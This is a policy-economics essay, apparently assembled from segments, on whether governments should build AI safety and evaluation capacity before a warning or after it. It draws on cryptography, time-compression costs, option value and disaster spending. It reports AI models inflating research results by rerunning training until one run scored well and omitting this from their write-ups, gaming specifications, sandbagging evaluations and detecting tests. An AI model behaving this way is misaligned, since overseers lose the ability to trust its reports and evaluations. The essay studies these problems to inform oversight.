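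The warning then came from an unexpected source, the testing of unreleased AI models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses this way in some of the cryptography now in use. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. They do not affect the new standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

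The two companies had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. That leaves them at most seven months to switch to standards that others spent nearly eight years developing. If NIST had waited for this warning to start and worked at the same pace, it would have published its standards in 2034.

For everyone else, the switch to quantum-resistant encryption is far from finished. People had been working towards a date of 2029, according to *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026), a database specialist's blog post. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American systems to move faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that these operators already faced a 1 January deadline under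 the agency's existing plan, and that researchers expect attacks to improve.

Some of the damage also cannot be undone. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they can keep until they can read them, and warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Having the standards ready did not make organisations install them, and those that waited for a clear warning now have to hurry.

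The case is encouraging for safety capacity in two ways. First, the preparation was useful against a danger its planners had not had in mind, which weakens the objection that early work will prepare for the wrong threat. Second, the warning came because the companies test what their models can do before releasing them.

But it was partly luck that the new weaknesses lay in the old mathematics. Two of the three standards rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Anthropic has just published four papers on such problems. These papers do not show that the standards are weak, but if AI had found its first serious flaw there, eight years of work would have achieved much less. NIST had partly guarded against this by including a third standard that does not use lattices. The NSA now urges operators to build systems that let them easily replace one algorithm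 with another. This prepares them for unknown dangers, and is probably a better model for AI safety than any single standard.

Cryptographers knew in 1994 what a quantum computer would break, so they could specify the replacement long before they needed it. Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for controlling a superhuman AI.

### What would settle the question

Several of these disagreements should be resolved soon. If the sceptics are right that OpenAI was using up a backlog, the loss of its next few models should fall more slowly, back towards 0.022 a year. If it is still falling at 0.156 a year at the end of 2027, the backlog explanation will be hard to defend. Figures from other companies would help because the companies did not all stall at the same time. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but he points out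 that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, where models learn to do most of the things people worry about.

The ECI is a cleaner test of whether AI is accelerating its own development. nostalgebraist's account allows each company's rate of progress on the ECI to double once. A second doubling at Anthropic or OpenAI, without a new training method to explain it, would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's view, while a steady rate through 2027 would be evidence against it. RAND suggests two other signs that longer timelines need revising: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

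None of this measures the warning lead directly. To do that, someone would have to record when evaluators first detected each dangerous ability and when anyone first used it to do harm. We would learn more about t from a dozen such cases than from any forecast. If the typical gap were three years, a government could safely leave much of the expansion of its testing teams until after a warning, but if it were three months, the government would have to start almost everything in the table of lead times beforehand.

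Lead times are easier to find out, because a government can test them at any time. It can hire a team to try to steal a model's weights, with the developer's consent, and repeat the attempt every year until it fails. It can also measure how long its officials take to verify a reported flaw like the one Amazon found. In June 2026 officials had about a day to verify that flaw, and it is unclear whether they tried.

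## Whether more money can make capacity grow faster

A government that waits for a warning will probably be frightened when it comes and willing to spend a lot. If that money can shorten the lead time, waiting is much safer than it has looked so far.

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, gave this obstacle its usual name, time-compression diseconomies, meaning the extra costs or poorer results of building something in less time than normal. They wanted to explain why companies struggle to copy a successful rival, and they compared a company's know-how to the water in a leaky bathtub. A manager can open the tap at once by spending more, but the level rises only gradually. Spending twice as much for half as long also produces less know-how. Their example is a business student who learns less in a one-year course than in a two-year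 one, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

Cook and Corlouer assumed a severe version of this for research budgets in their model of safety funding. Dierickx and Cool add that many assets do not behave this way at all.

### Why hurrying costs more

An organisation can absorb only so many newcomers at once, because the people who could train them are also doing the work. Some steps must happen in order. Engineers cannot design a secure laboratory until someone has decided which attackers it must keep out, and evaluators cannot bring a leading model's weights into the laboratory until it is finished. A team also cannot learn whether this year's tests predict next year's misuse until next year. Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018), in *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, simulated how limits on absorption and the cycle time of the work slow the growth of a company's resources.

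Software engineers know the training problem as Brooks's law. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have two months left to do nine person-months of work, so the manager adds two more. One of the experienced programmers spends the first month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people in the second month, so they miss the deadline.

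In Brooks's own example, adding programmers speeds the project up, contrary to his law. The five programmers would finish after about 2.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed 3. The project finishes later only if dividing up the work again and keeping everyone informed takes enough extra time. It may well do so, since a team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk and a team of 50 contains 1,225. Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification. It applies best to people who arrive near the end, when little time remains to make up for the time spent training them.

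### What hurrying costs in industry

In the best-known measurement, from 1971, Edwin Mansfield asked managers what their development projects would have cost at other speeds. He found that finishing 1 per cent sooner costs about 1.75 per cent more on average. *The Effect of Market-Entry Timing on a Firm's Speed and Cost* (Lee, 2023) also cites Mansfield's later figure of 4.3 per cent for electrical goods and instruments. At that rate, finishing the 386 processor two weeks earlier would have cost Intel $8.6 million.

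If the exponent of 1.75 held at any speed, halving the building time would multiply the cost by 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. The table applies this to the worked example and its illustrative numbers (p = 0.2, L = 100, I = 10). In the example, capacity normally takes two years to build, the danger arrives on average two years after the warning, and building now is worth 10.

| Building time after the warning | Cost | Chance of being ready | Value of waiting |
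|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, the normal time | 10 | 37% | 5.4 |
| 16 months | 20 | 51% | 6.2 |
| 1 year | 34 | 61% | 5.4 |
| 6 months | 113 | 78% | −7.1 |
| 1 year, at no extra cost | 10 | 61% | 10.1 |

At Mansfield's price, the option to hurry adds less than 1 to the value of waiting. If the loss is 1,000, the best building time is about six months, and hurrying raises the value of waiting from 72 to 133, which is still less than the 190 from building now. The option to hurry makes waiting better than building now only in the last row, where building faster costs nothing extra.

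In at least one industry, companies could often have saved money by building faster. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how cost varied with building time in 459 oil and gas projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. About 88 per cent of the projects would have been cheaper if built faster, and finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. Only 12 per cent would have incurred the extra cost that Mansfield's figure suggests.

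Both results can be right, because going slowly also costs money. Suppose a project costs 1 for each month it lasts, in wages and hired equipment, plus 144 divided by the number of months, for the effort of going fast. It costs 30 if it takes 24 months, 24 if it takes 12, 30 again if it takes 6, and 51 if it takes 3. A company that takes 24 months can halve its time and save money, while one that already takes 12 can't go faster without paying more. Most of the companies Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida studied seem to have been taking longer than the cheapest schedule. Mansfield asked managers about speeding up plans that they presumably already considered efficient.

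Governments may well have more slack than oil companies. The EU probably didn't need all of the five years between proposing its AI Act and appointing the Act's scientific panel. But money does not necessarily remove slack. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that companies wasted less time if they were larger, invested more in research, had more experienced managers, or worked in politically stable countries, and a government can't buy any of these advantages quickly.

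Lee found that, as expected, building faster cost more in a neighbouring industry, liquefied natural gas, between 1996 and 2007. Companies that entered the market late built faster and paid more in total, but speeding up added less to their costs, which is consistent with their having learned from the early entrants. A government that sets up an evaluation team late could similarly copy Britain's published testing software. This is a decent reason for a small country to let others go first, but it fails if every country reasons the same way.

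A secure laboratory is enough like a gas plant for these figures to be a rough guide. An evaluation team is more like a clinic, and the evidence from clinics is less encouraging. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) studied British fertility clinics, where success is easy to count. The clinics that grew fastest improved their success rates more slowly than those that built up experience gradually. The gap was wider at clinics that mainly treated complex cases and narrower at those that employed someone to coordinate the different specialists.

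A gas company can see the penalty for haste in its costs, but in the clinics the penalty was failed treatments. A hurried evaluation team could likewise have the headcount and budget that ministers asked for and still miss a dangerous model. AI emergencies may involve biologists, security engineers and lawyers at once, so they are surely complex cases in Srikanth and colleagues' sense. If their result carries over, a good coordinator would be among the best early hires.

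### How the starting team limits growth

Suppose that it takes six months to train an evaluator, and that each experienced evaluator can train one newcomer at a time. Half the experienced staff teach while the other half keep testing models. A team of N trained people then has 1.5N after six months, and after n rounds of training it has

N × 1.5ⁿ.

The table shows how long a team takes to reach 100 trained people. These numbers are also illustrative, and the average warning lead is again two years.

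| Trained staff at the warning | Time to reach 100, half teaching | Chance of being ready | Time to reach 100, everyone teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 years | 14% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 22% | 2 years |
| 30 | 18 months | 47% | 1 year |
| 50 | 1 year | 61% | 6 months |

The formula does not include the budget because once every teacher has a newcomer, the team can only use more money to hire people whom nobody has time to train. The team could have everyone teach, but then it would stop testing models during the emergency. It could also give each teacher two newcomers and grow from 10 people to 100 in two years instead of three, but the newcomers might learn less, like the staff of the fast-growing clinics.

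Adding 20 people saves 18 months if the team starts with 10, but only six months if it starts with 50. This is the strongest reason to keep a standing core and not to make it too small.

One way round the formula is to hire people whom someone else has trained. Britain's institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which probably helps explain how it published test results within 13 months. A government acting alone can do the same, but after an alarming public warning, a dozen governments and every large AI company would want the same few hundred people. Salaries would rise, but the number of experienced evaluators in the world would still grow only as fast as the existing ones could train more. Some of those who moved would also leave gaps in the companies' safety teams.

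### Whether AI labour removes the limit

AI agents do not need six months of training, and a government could rent a thousand copies of one in an afternoon. If these agents could do an evaluator's whole job, the size of the starting team would hardly limit how fast capacity could grow.

AI models already do much of the research and development work inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI's model post-trained a smaller one from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic said in June 2026 that humans made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in the incremental work between major breakthroughs. By September it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).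 The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure very different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks lines of code changed and experiments run, among other things, but more code and experiments do not always mean proportionally more progress.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could do a whole research project. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI measured their results against a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

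On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released later, still could not match the human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training.

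Inventing a training method is harder than most of what an evaluation team does, so Epoch's test may understate how useful AI would be to such a team. Agents do much better on ordinary research work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the best models tasks from their own institute, such as planning research projects, and the models scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the open-ended research.

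AI models' research abilities are also improving month by month. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave models 45 research tasks and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7 per cent on average, against 24.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on the pretraining tasks. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so these figures are better for comparing models with one another than with people.

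For safety capacity, the inflated results in Epoch's test matter more than the low scores. If AI agents are known to repeat an experiment until it comes out well, an evaluation team cannot rely on an agent's results to tell a minister that a model is safe, and someone experienced has to check them. The same problem appeared when Fable beat the human record for training a small image-recognition model by 7.6 per cent. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that people had to regrade much of its work to separate the real speed-up from the gaming.

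The time that people spend checking then limits how much AI can help. Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of an evaluation team's work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent, mostly checking and deciding, as slow as before. The team gets through

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

times as much work, so 28 people can do the work of 100. A team of 10 can grow to that size in 18 months instead of three years. If so much needs checking that AI speeds up only half the work, the team needs 55 people and two and a half years. Better AI would help mainly by making results that people can trust without redoing them, and computer-checked proofs show that this is possible in at least one field.

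AI labour can also bring the danger closer. In the worked example, the chance of finishing in time depends on the lead time divided by the average warning lead. If AI halves both, the chance stays the same. The chance falls if developers use AI more fully than evaluators do, which seems likely because developers have the newest models first and more computing power to run them on. Steps that AI cannot speed up become more likely to finish too late. For example, a security clearance that takes six months has a 78 per cent chance of arriving in time if the average warning lead is two years, but only a 61 per cent chance if AI cuts that lead to one year.

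### Trust, authority and experience

AI can plausibly speed up writing tests, reading thousands of a model's answers, searching for security flaws and drafting emergency plans, but it can do less to get a company to give evaluators access.

Dierickx and Cool use trust as an example of something a company cannot buy. Customers come to trust a firm through years of honest dealing, and trying to pay for their trust gives them a reason to doubt the firm. Even established evaluators get only part of what they want. Anthropic gave METR unusually close access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A new agency would have the same difficulty even with a large budget and excellent AI agents, and it would have had less time to show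 that it can keep a secret.

A government can replace some of this trust with legal authority by requiring companies to grant access. Neither money nor AI determines how quickly it gets that authority. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but a divided legislature may take years to pass it. A government may get the authority quickly after an obvious disaster but slowly after an ambiguous warning, when it would be more useful.

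AI could do more than one might expect to help people gain experience. People who have never handled an AI emergency could practise on simulated ones, with AI agents playing the escaped model, the cloud company and a confused minister. A team could go through thirty simulations in a year, while real emergencies will hopefully be rare. Nobody knows how well this practice would prepare people for a real emergency. Simulated ministers may be easier to persuade than real ones, and years of small orders did not prepare the American vaccine sites for a pandemic.

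Dierickx and Cool also point out that one asset can be hard to build without another, as when a company learns to improve its products from the complaints that reach its repair staff. AI labour probably also depends on other assets. A government with 30 experienced evaluators, a secure laboratory and access to the latest models could put a thousand agents to work on the day of the warning. With none of these, it could still rent the agents, but it would have no model for them to test and nobody able to tell whether their report was true.

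## Whether waiting brings information, and how much of the spending is lost

The case for waiting depends on the assumptions that evidence about the danger will arrive whether or not anyone pays for it, and that money spent on capacity cannot be recovered. In the worked example, with its illustrative numbers, waiting was worth 18 because the government learned for free whether the danger was real and saved the whole 10 if it was not. Both assumptions make waiting look better than it is, and the one about information is less plausible.

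### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about their piece of wild land would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. In 1984 the economist Myrick Freeman objected that the owner might have to develop some of the land to learn what development would bring, which changes their conclusions. Fisher and Hanemann accepted the point in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985). They called the original case independent learning and Freeman's case dependent learning, and thought it obvious that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

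They doubted that Freeman's case was common. An oil company may well have to drill exploratory wells off California to learn whether there is oil. But the main uncertainty about wild land is usually what it is worth undeveloped, for example whether its plants have medicinal uses, and biologists can study that without anyone clearing the land. Their research costs money and somebody has to decide to start it, but it counts as independent learning because it does not require development.

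This is a good argument for waiting to develop land, but not for waiting to build safety capacity. The biologists are separate from the development the owner is considering, whereas evaluators are a large part of what the government would be buying. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that in the standard model the information decision-makers receive does not depend on their actions. That does not hold here, because a government's decision whether to hire evaluators affects how much it will know.

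That doesn't mean it should build everything. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal all there was to learn, so developing a tiny plot would be enough. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right amount depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish.

Suppose that in the worked example the government learns about the risks only if it pays for an evaluation team, and that it can build the rest of its capacity instantly. The team sometimes misses a real danger and sometimes raises a false alarm.

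| Cost of the team | Real dangers detected | False alarms when there is no danger | Chance of danger after a clean result | Value after paying for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no team) | – | – | – | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 13.5% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 11.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.7 |

The team that costs 2 is the best buy. The cheapest team is a waste of money because the government would build regardless of what it found. Building breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of danger, and even a clean result from that team leaves the chance above 10 per cent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi 1985) states the general principle that the prospect of learning should not affect a decision if nothing one could learn would show the decision to be wrong.

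The principle weakens the case for waiting for more evidence before preparing for a very large catastrophe. If the loss is 1,000, building breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of danger, and only the most expensive team could find evidence that would justify not building. Better evidence might still help the government decide what to build.

### Costs that only building reveals

A builder may also be unsure how much the project will cost. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) distinguishes two kinds of cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how hard the work will be, and only doing the work resolves it. Input cost uncertainty is about wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not anyone is building.

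Technical uncertainty works as it does in Roberts and Weitzman's staged projects. In Pindyck's example, a project pays $2.80 on completion. Its first phase costs $1, and it has an even chance of needing a second phase that costs $4. The NPV is −$0.20 if the firm commits to finishing the project, but starting is worth $0.40 because the firm can stop after the first phase if the second proves necessary.

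Input cost uncertainty works like the uncertain price in the widget factory example. A project that pays $3.20 would cost $3 to build today and either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Building now is worth $0.20, but waiting a year and building only if the cost falls is worth $0.60 on average, ignoring interest. Both technical and input cost uncertainty make the opportunity to invest more valuable, but technical uncertainty is a reason to start, while input cost uncertainty is a reason to wait.

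Safety capacity involves both. The only way to find out how hard it is to catch a model hiding its abilities, or to keep a hostile state from stealing its weights, is to try. The price of processors and the salaries of evaluators will change whatever the government does. A government could therefore start work on testing methods and trial break-ins now and put off buying most of its processors.

Pindyck's basic model assumes the value of the finished project is known, but the value of safety capacity is far less certain than its cost. The same distinction still seems to apply to uncertainty about value. Some of the uncertainty about the danger will shrink as companies release new models and people use them, and some will shrink only if someone runs the right experiment.

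### The evidence that people are waiting for

In the 2026 edition of the report that introduced the "evidence dilemma", Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. Researchers do not understand AI models well enough to predict their behaviour, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Developers also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Waiting does not by itself remove either cause. An unpublished test result, for example, can stay unpublished for years.

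The previous edition was blunter about delay, warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, describes the same dilemma and calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

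In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that there were now early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. An advocate of waiting could fairly cite this as information gained by waiting a year, but much of it came from people who were testing models. For a government with no evaluators of its own, it was independent learning that somebody else paid for. Such a government can keep learning this way only as long as others keep paying for the tests and publish what they find, and developers have commercial reasons not to publish everything.

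A delay is more useful when somebody uses it for testing. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time for assessments of what the model could do. The public launch followed on 9 July 2026. Without anyone to carry out the assessments, the government would have learned very little from the same delay.

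Reporting incidents costs less than testing. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well companies' safety practices work. California and the European Union have begun to require some reporting from developers, but too recently to judge the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of where AI researchers agree, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting that generates evidence. The option models leave out another reason to start early. Many near misses that happen before a reporting system opens are lost for good, so a government that opens one in 2028 will not have the trend from 2026 to compare with.

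Learning by acting has its own risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a July 2026 Anthropic report on three real-world incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

The more serious objection to relying on evaluations is that they may mislead. Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without sandbagging, scores can miss a problem. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, training language models to sound warm raised their rate of errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, by 10 to 30 percentage points, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

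Suppose the government in the example hires the team that costs 2 and believes the team detects 90 per cent of real dangers, but sandbagging has cut the true figure to 50 per cent. If the government builds only after an alarm, it gets 8.2 before paying the team, which is less than the 10 it would get by building without a test.

The possibility that models hide dangerous abilities during tests weakens the case for waiting more than the case for evaluators. Evaluations can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are worse at ruling one out, because the model may be hiding it. Yet waiting saves money only if the danger is ruled out, since a government that learns the danger is real has to pay anyway. If nobody can reliably rule it out, waiting for that result has little value.

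### A rule for when nobody knows how people will learn

Regulators seldom know whether a developer is learning mostly from use or from the passage of time, or what it has found. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works in all these cases. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may be harmful, and it cannot scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. The firm is more willing than society to take risks, either because others bear part of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

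The best rule is a limit on how far the firm may scale up the technology, adjusted as evidence arrives. In each period, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may choose any level up to that limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology, whatever the firm learns and however it learns it.

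A simple example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a safe technology gives society a benefit of 1, a harmful one does damage of 4, and the firm bears only half the damage. Considering only the present period, society would want the firm to stop once the chance of harm passed 20 per cent, but the firm would continue until it passed 33 per cent. So whenever the firm holds back voluntarily, society would want it to hold back too, and the regulator only has to prevent it from moving too fast.

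In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo recommended a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota on experiments. They noted that labs that disagree with the regulator have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. Of the rules with the strongest guarantee in the newer model, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. A firm facing it has no reason to change its pace merely to influence the next rule.

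The strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information. With the numbers above, a regulator that expects to learn nothing would ban the technology if it thought the chance of harm was 25 per cent, and would set no limit if it thought the chance was 15 per cent. Evaluators would let it set a limit in between and adjust it as evidence came in. The model treats the regulator's information as given and free, so it cannot show how much to spend on evaluators. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't say who should set the limit or how to enforce it.

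They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks "premature" in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This is a fair argument for learning by doing, at least for systems like those built so far.

### The share of the money that comes back

The worked example has so far treated the whole cost of capacity, I = 10, as lost if the danger is not real. Let r now be the share that the government can recover in that case, by selling things or using them for something else. Building now is then worth

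pL − I + (1 − p)rI,

and waiting is still worth p(qL − I), where q is the chance that capacity begun at the warning is ready in time. Building now is better when

pL(1 − q) > (1 − p)(1 − r)I.

The left-hand side is the expected loss from being late, and the right-hand side is the expected waste.

| Share recoverable, r | Value of building now | Build now if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.60 |
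| 0.25 | 12 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 0.96 |

If half the money is recoverable, a government should wait only if it has at least an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time after a warning. Nobody has measured r for safety capacity, but the parts clearly differ:

| Part of the capacity | If the danger proves unreal | As AI models change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Can test AI for hospitals or tax offices, or work elsewhere | Most skills carry over |
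| Test questions | Little use | Go out of date fast but are quick to rewrite |
| Processors | Can be sold or do other computing | Lose value as better ones appear |
| Secure laboratory | Can protect other secrets | May be too small for later models |
| Emergency plans and contacts | Help with ordinary cyberattacks | Need regular practice |
| Rules tied to a technical threshold | Little use | May miss new kinds of model |

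Resale prices can be a poor guide to r. Pindyck points out that the cost of a petrochemical plant is mostly sunk even though its owner can sell it, because a plant that has become a bad investment for one company is probably a bad investment for the others. For AI, r depends largely on why the danger turned out not to be real. If AI becomes powerful but is safe, companies will want processors and engineers just when the government no longer needs them, and r will be high. If AI progress stalls instead, everyone will be selling at once, and r will be low.

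### Early work that goes out of date

Even if the danger is real, capacity can also lose its value if AI changes after the government builds it. For example, some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may make such thresholds less effective.

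Suppose that half of the capacity is obsolete by the time the danger becomes clear and the government has to replace it for 5. This adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected cost, but the lost time can matter much more. If nothing works until the new half is ready, and replacing it takes as long as building everything from scratch, starting early saves no time. With q at 0.3, building now is then worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 − 1 = −5, compared with 4 for waiting. If the government can replace the obsolete half quickly enough to have an 80 per cent chance of being ready in time, building now is worth 5, slightly more than waiting.

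A government should therefore worry less about whether a part will become obsolete than about how long it would take to replace. Test questions go out of date within months, but an experienced team can write new ones in weeks. A secure laboratory that is too small for the next generation of models could leave the government a year or more behind. Early work can also keep its value in ways nobody planned, as the new encryption standards did when AI found weaknesses in the old ones.

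### Programmes that are hard to end

Adner and Levinthal's argument about research projects suggests that a programme is often harder to stop than to start. Supporters of early investment sometimes assume the opposite when they argue that a government should keep safety research going when in doubt. A government programme also has contractors and a minister who announced it, all with reasons to keep it going. If AI danger turns out to be small, the people best able to say so will be evaluators whose jobs depend on the programme.

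The government recovers money only if it closes the programme. If half the cost is recoverable but there is only an even chance of closure, r is in effect 0.25 rather than 0.5, and the threshold for q falls from 0.8 to 0.7. An unnecessary programme that stays open also needs upkeep. At 2.5 a year, the figure used earlier for a full-sized capacity, each extra year reduces the value of building now by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. When nothing is recoverable and q is 0.3, building now is worth 6 more than waiting before this upkeep is counted, so three years of it would remove the advantage. The standing core described earlier starts with a larger advantage, 12.4 − 4 = 8.4, and its upkeep of 0.5 reduces that by only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 a year, so it could stay open unnecessarily for 21 years before waiting looked better.

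The objection is therefore serious for large facilities but minor for small teams. Governments can also reduce the problem by taking evaluators on two-year secondments from universities and companies. These evaluators have jobs to go back to, so they have less reason to exaggerate the danger, and the government can shrink the team by not replacing them. However, they take their experience with them when they leave.

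Not every programme gains backers powerful enough to keep it funded. The American standby vaccine plants had the backing of contractors and a university and provided local jobs, but the health department still set aside no money to keep them ready.

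## Whether governments pay for preparation, and act when warned

Every model discussed so far assumes a decision-maker who invests when it is worthwhile, but governments often don't. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year in the United States. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009) report these figures in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* and ask whether voters are the reason so little is spent on preparation.

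### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending by programme and of damage to property and crops, for some 3,100 US counties. They counted compensation for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with relief, preparedness spending and damage over the previous three years. They controlled for each county's usual leanings and for national swings, so in effect they compared times when a county received more money with times when it received less.

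Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000. They found no evidence that preparedness spending won votes, and they could confidently reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of spending had the same effect.

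But only payments to individuals won votes. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect. This is discouraging for AI safety capacity, because it involves no payments to individuals before or after an emergency.

### Saving $15 by spending $1

How much neglecting preparation matters depends on whether preparation is a good investment. To test this, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Counties tend to receive this money after a bad disaster, and the following years usually bring less damage regardless of spending, so they controlled for earlier damage. They found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending reduced damage by 0.105 per cent.

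Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105 per cent of it is $49.4 million. One per cent of the preparedness spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Savings continue in later cycles, but Healy and Malhotra assumed that defences lose 6 per cent of their value a year, and they discounted future savings at 4 per cent. Over a four-year cycle these rates come to 26 and 17 per cent, so the total saving per dollar is

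7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.

The 95 per cent margin of error around the 0.105 gives a range for this figure of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, as Healy and Malhotra point out, and the next dollar will save less if governments fund the most urgent projects first. If the 0.105 held at any level of spending, the next dollar would save about $7 if the budget were doubled and about $1.20 if it were ten times as large.

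The return on disaster preparation is also poor evidence about much of AI safety capacity, which consists largely of response teams and emergency plans, because that return came mostly from other measures, such as flood control. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending on emergency response, such as training and contingency plans, and found no clear effect on damage. Their estimate is imprecise, though, and good emergency response may save lives more than it protects buildings.

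*Mitigation Saves* (2019), from the congressionally chartered National Institute of Building Sciences, also reached high figures, but by modelling the losses that projects would prevent over their lifetimes. It estimates that 23 years of federal grants cost $27.4 billion and will save $157.9 billion, or about $6 for each dollar. The ratio is 7 to 1 for floods, 5 to 1 for wind, and 3 to 1 for earthquakes and fires. Adopting the latest building codes saves $11 per dollar, while strengthening existing buildings saves $4.

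Most of these savings lie in disasters that have not happened yet, and a large part of them consists of deaths, injuries and trauma avoided, converted into money. A later edition, *Mitigation Saves* (2020), breaks down the grants against wind damage, which account for half the money:

| Benefits counted | Saved per $1, all federal grants | Saved per $1, wind grants |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.80 | $5.10 |
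| All except deaths, injuries and trauma | $3.30 | $0.60 |
| Property only | $2.10 | $0.30 |

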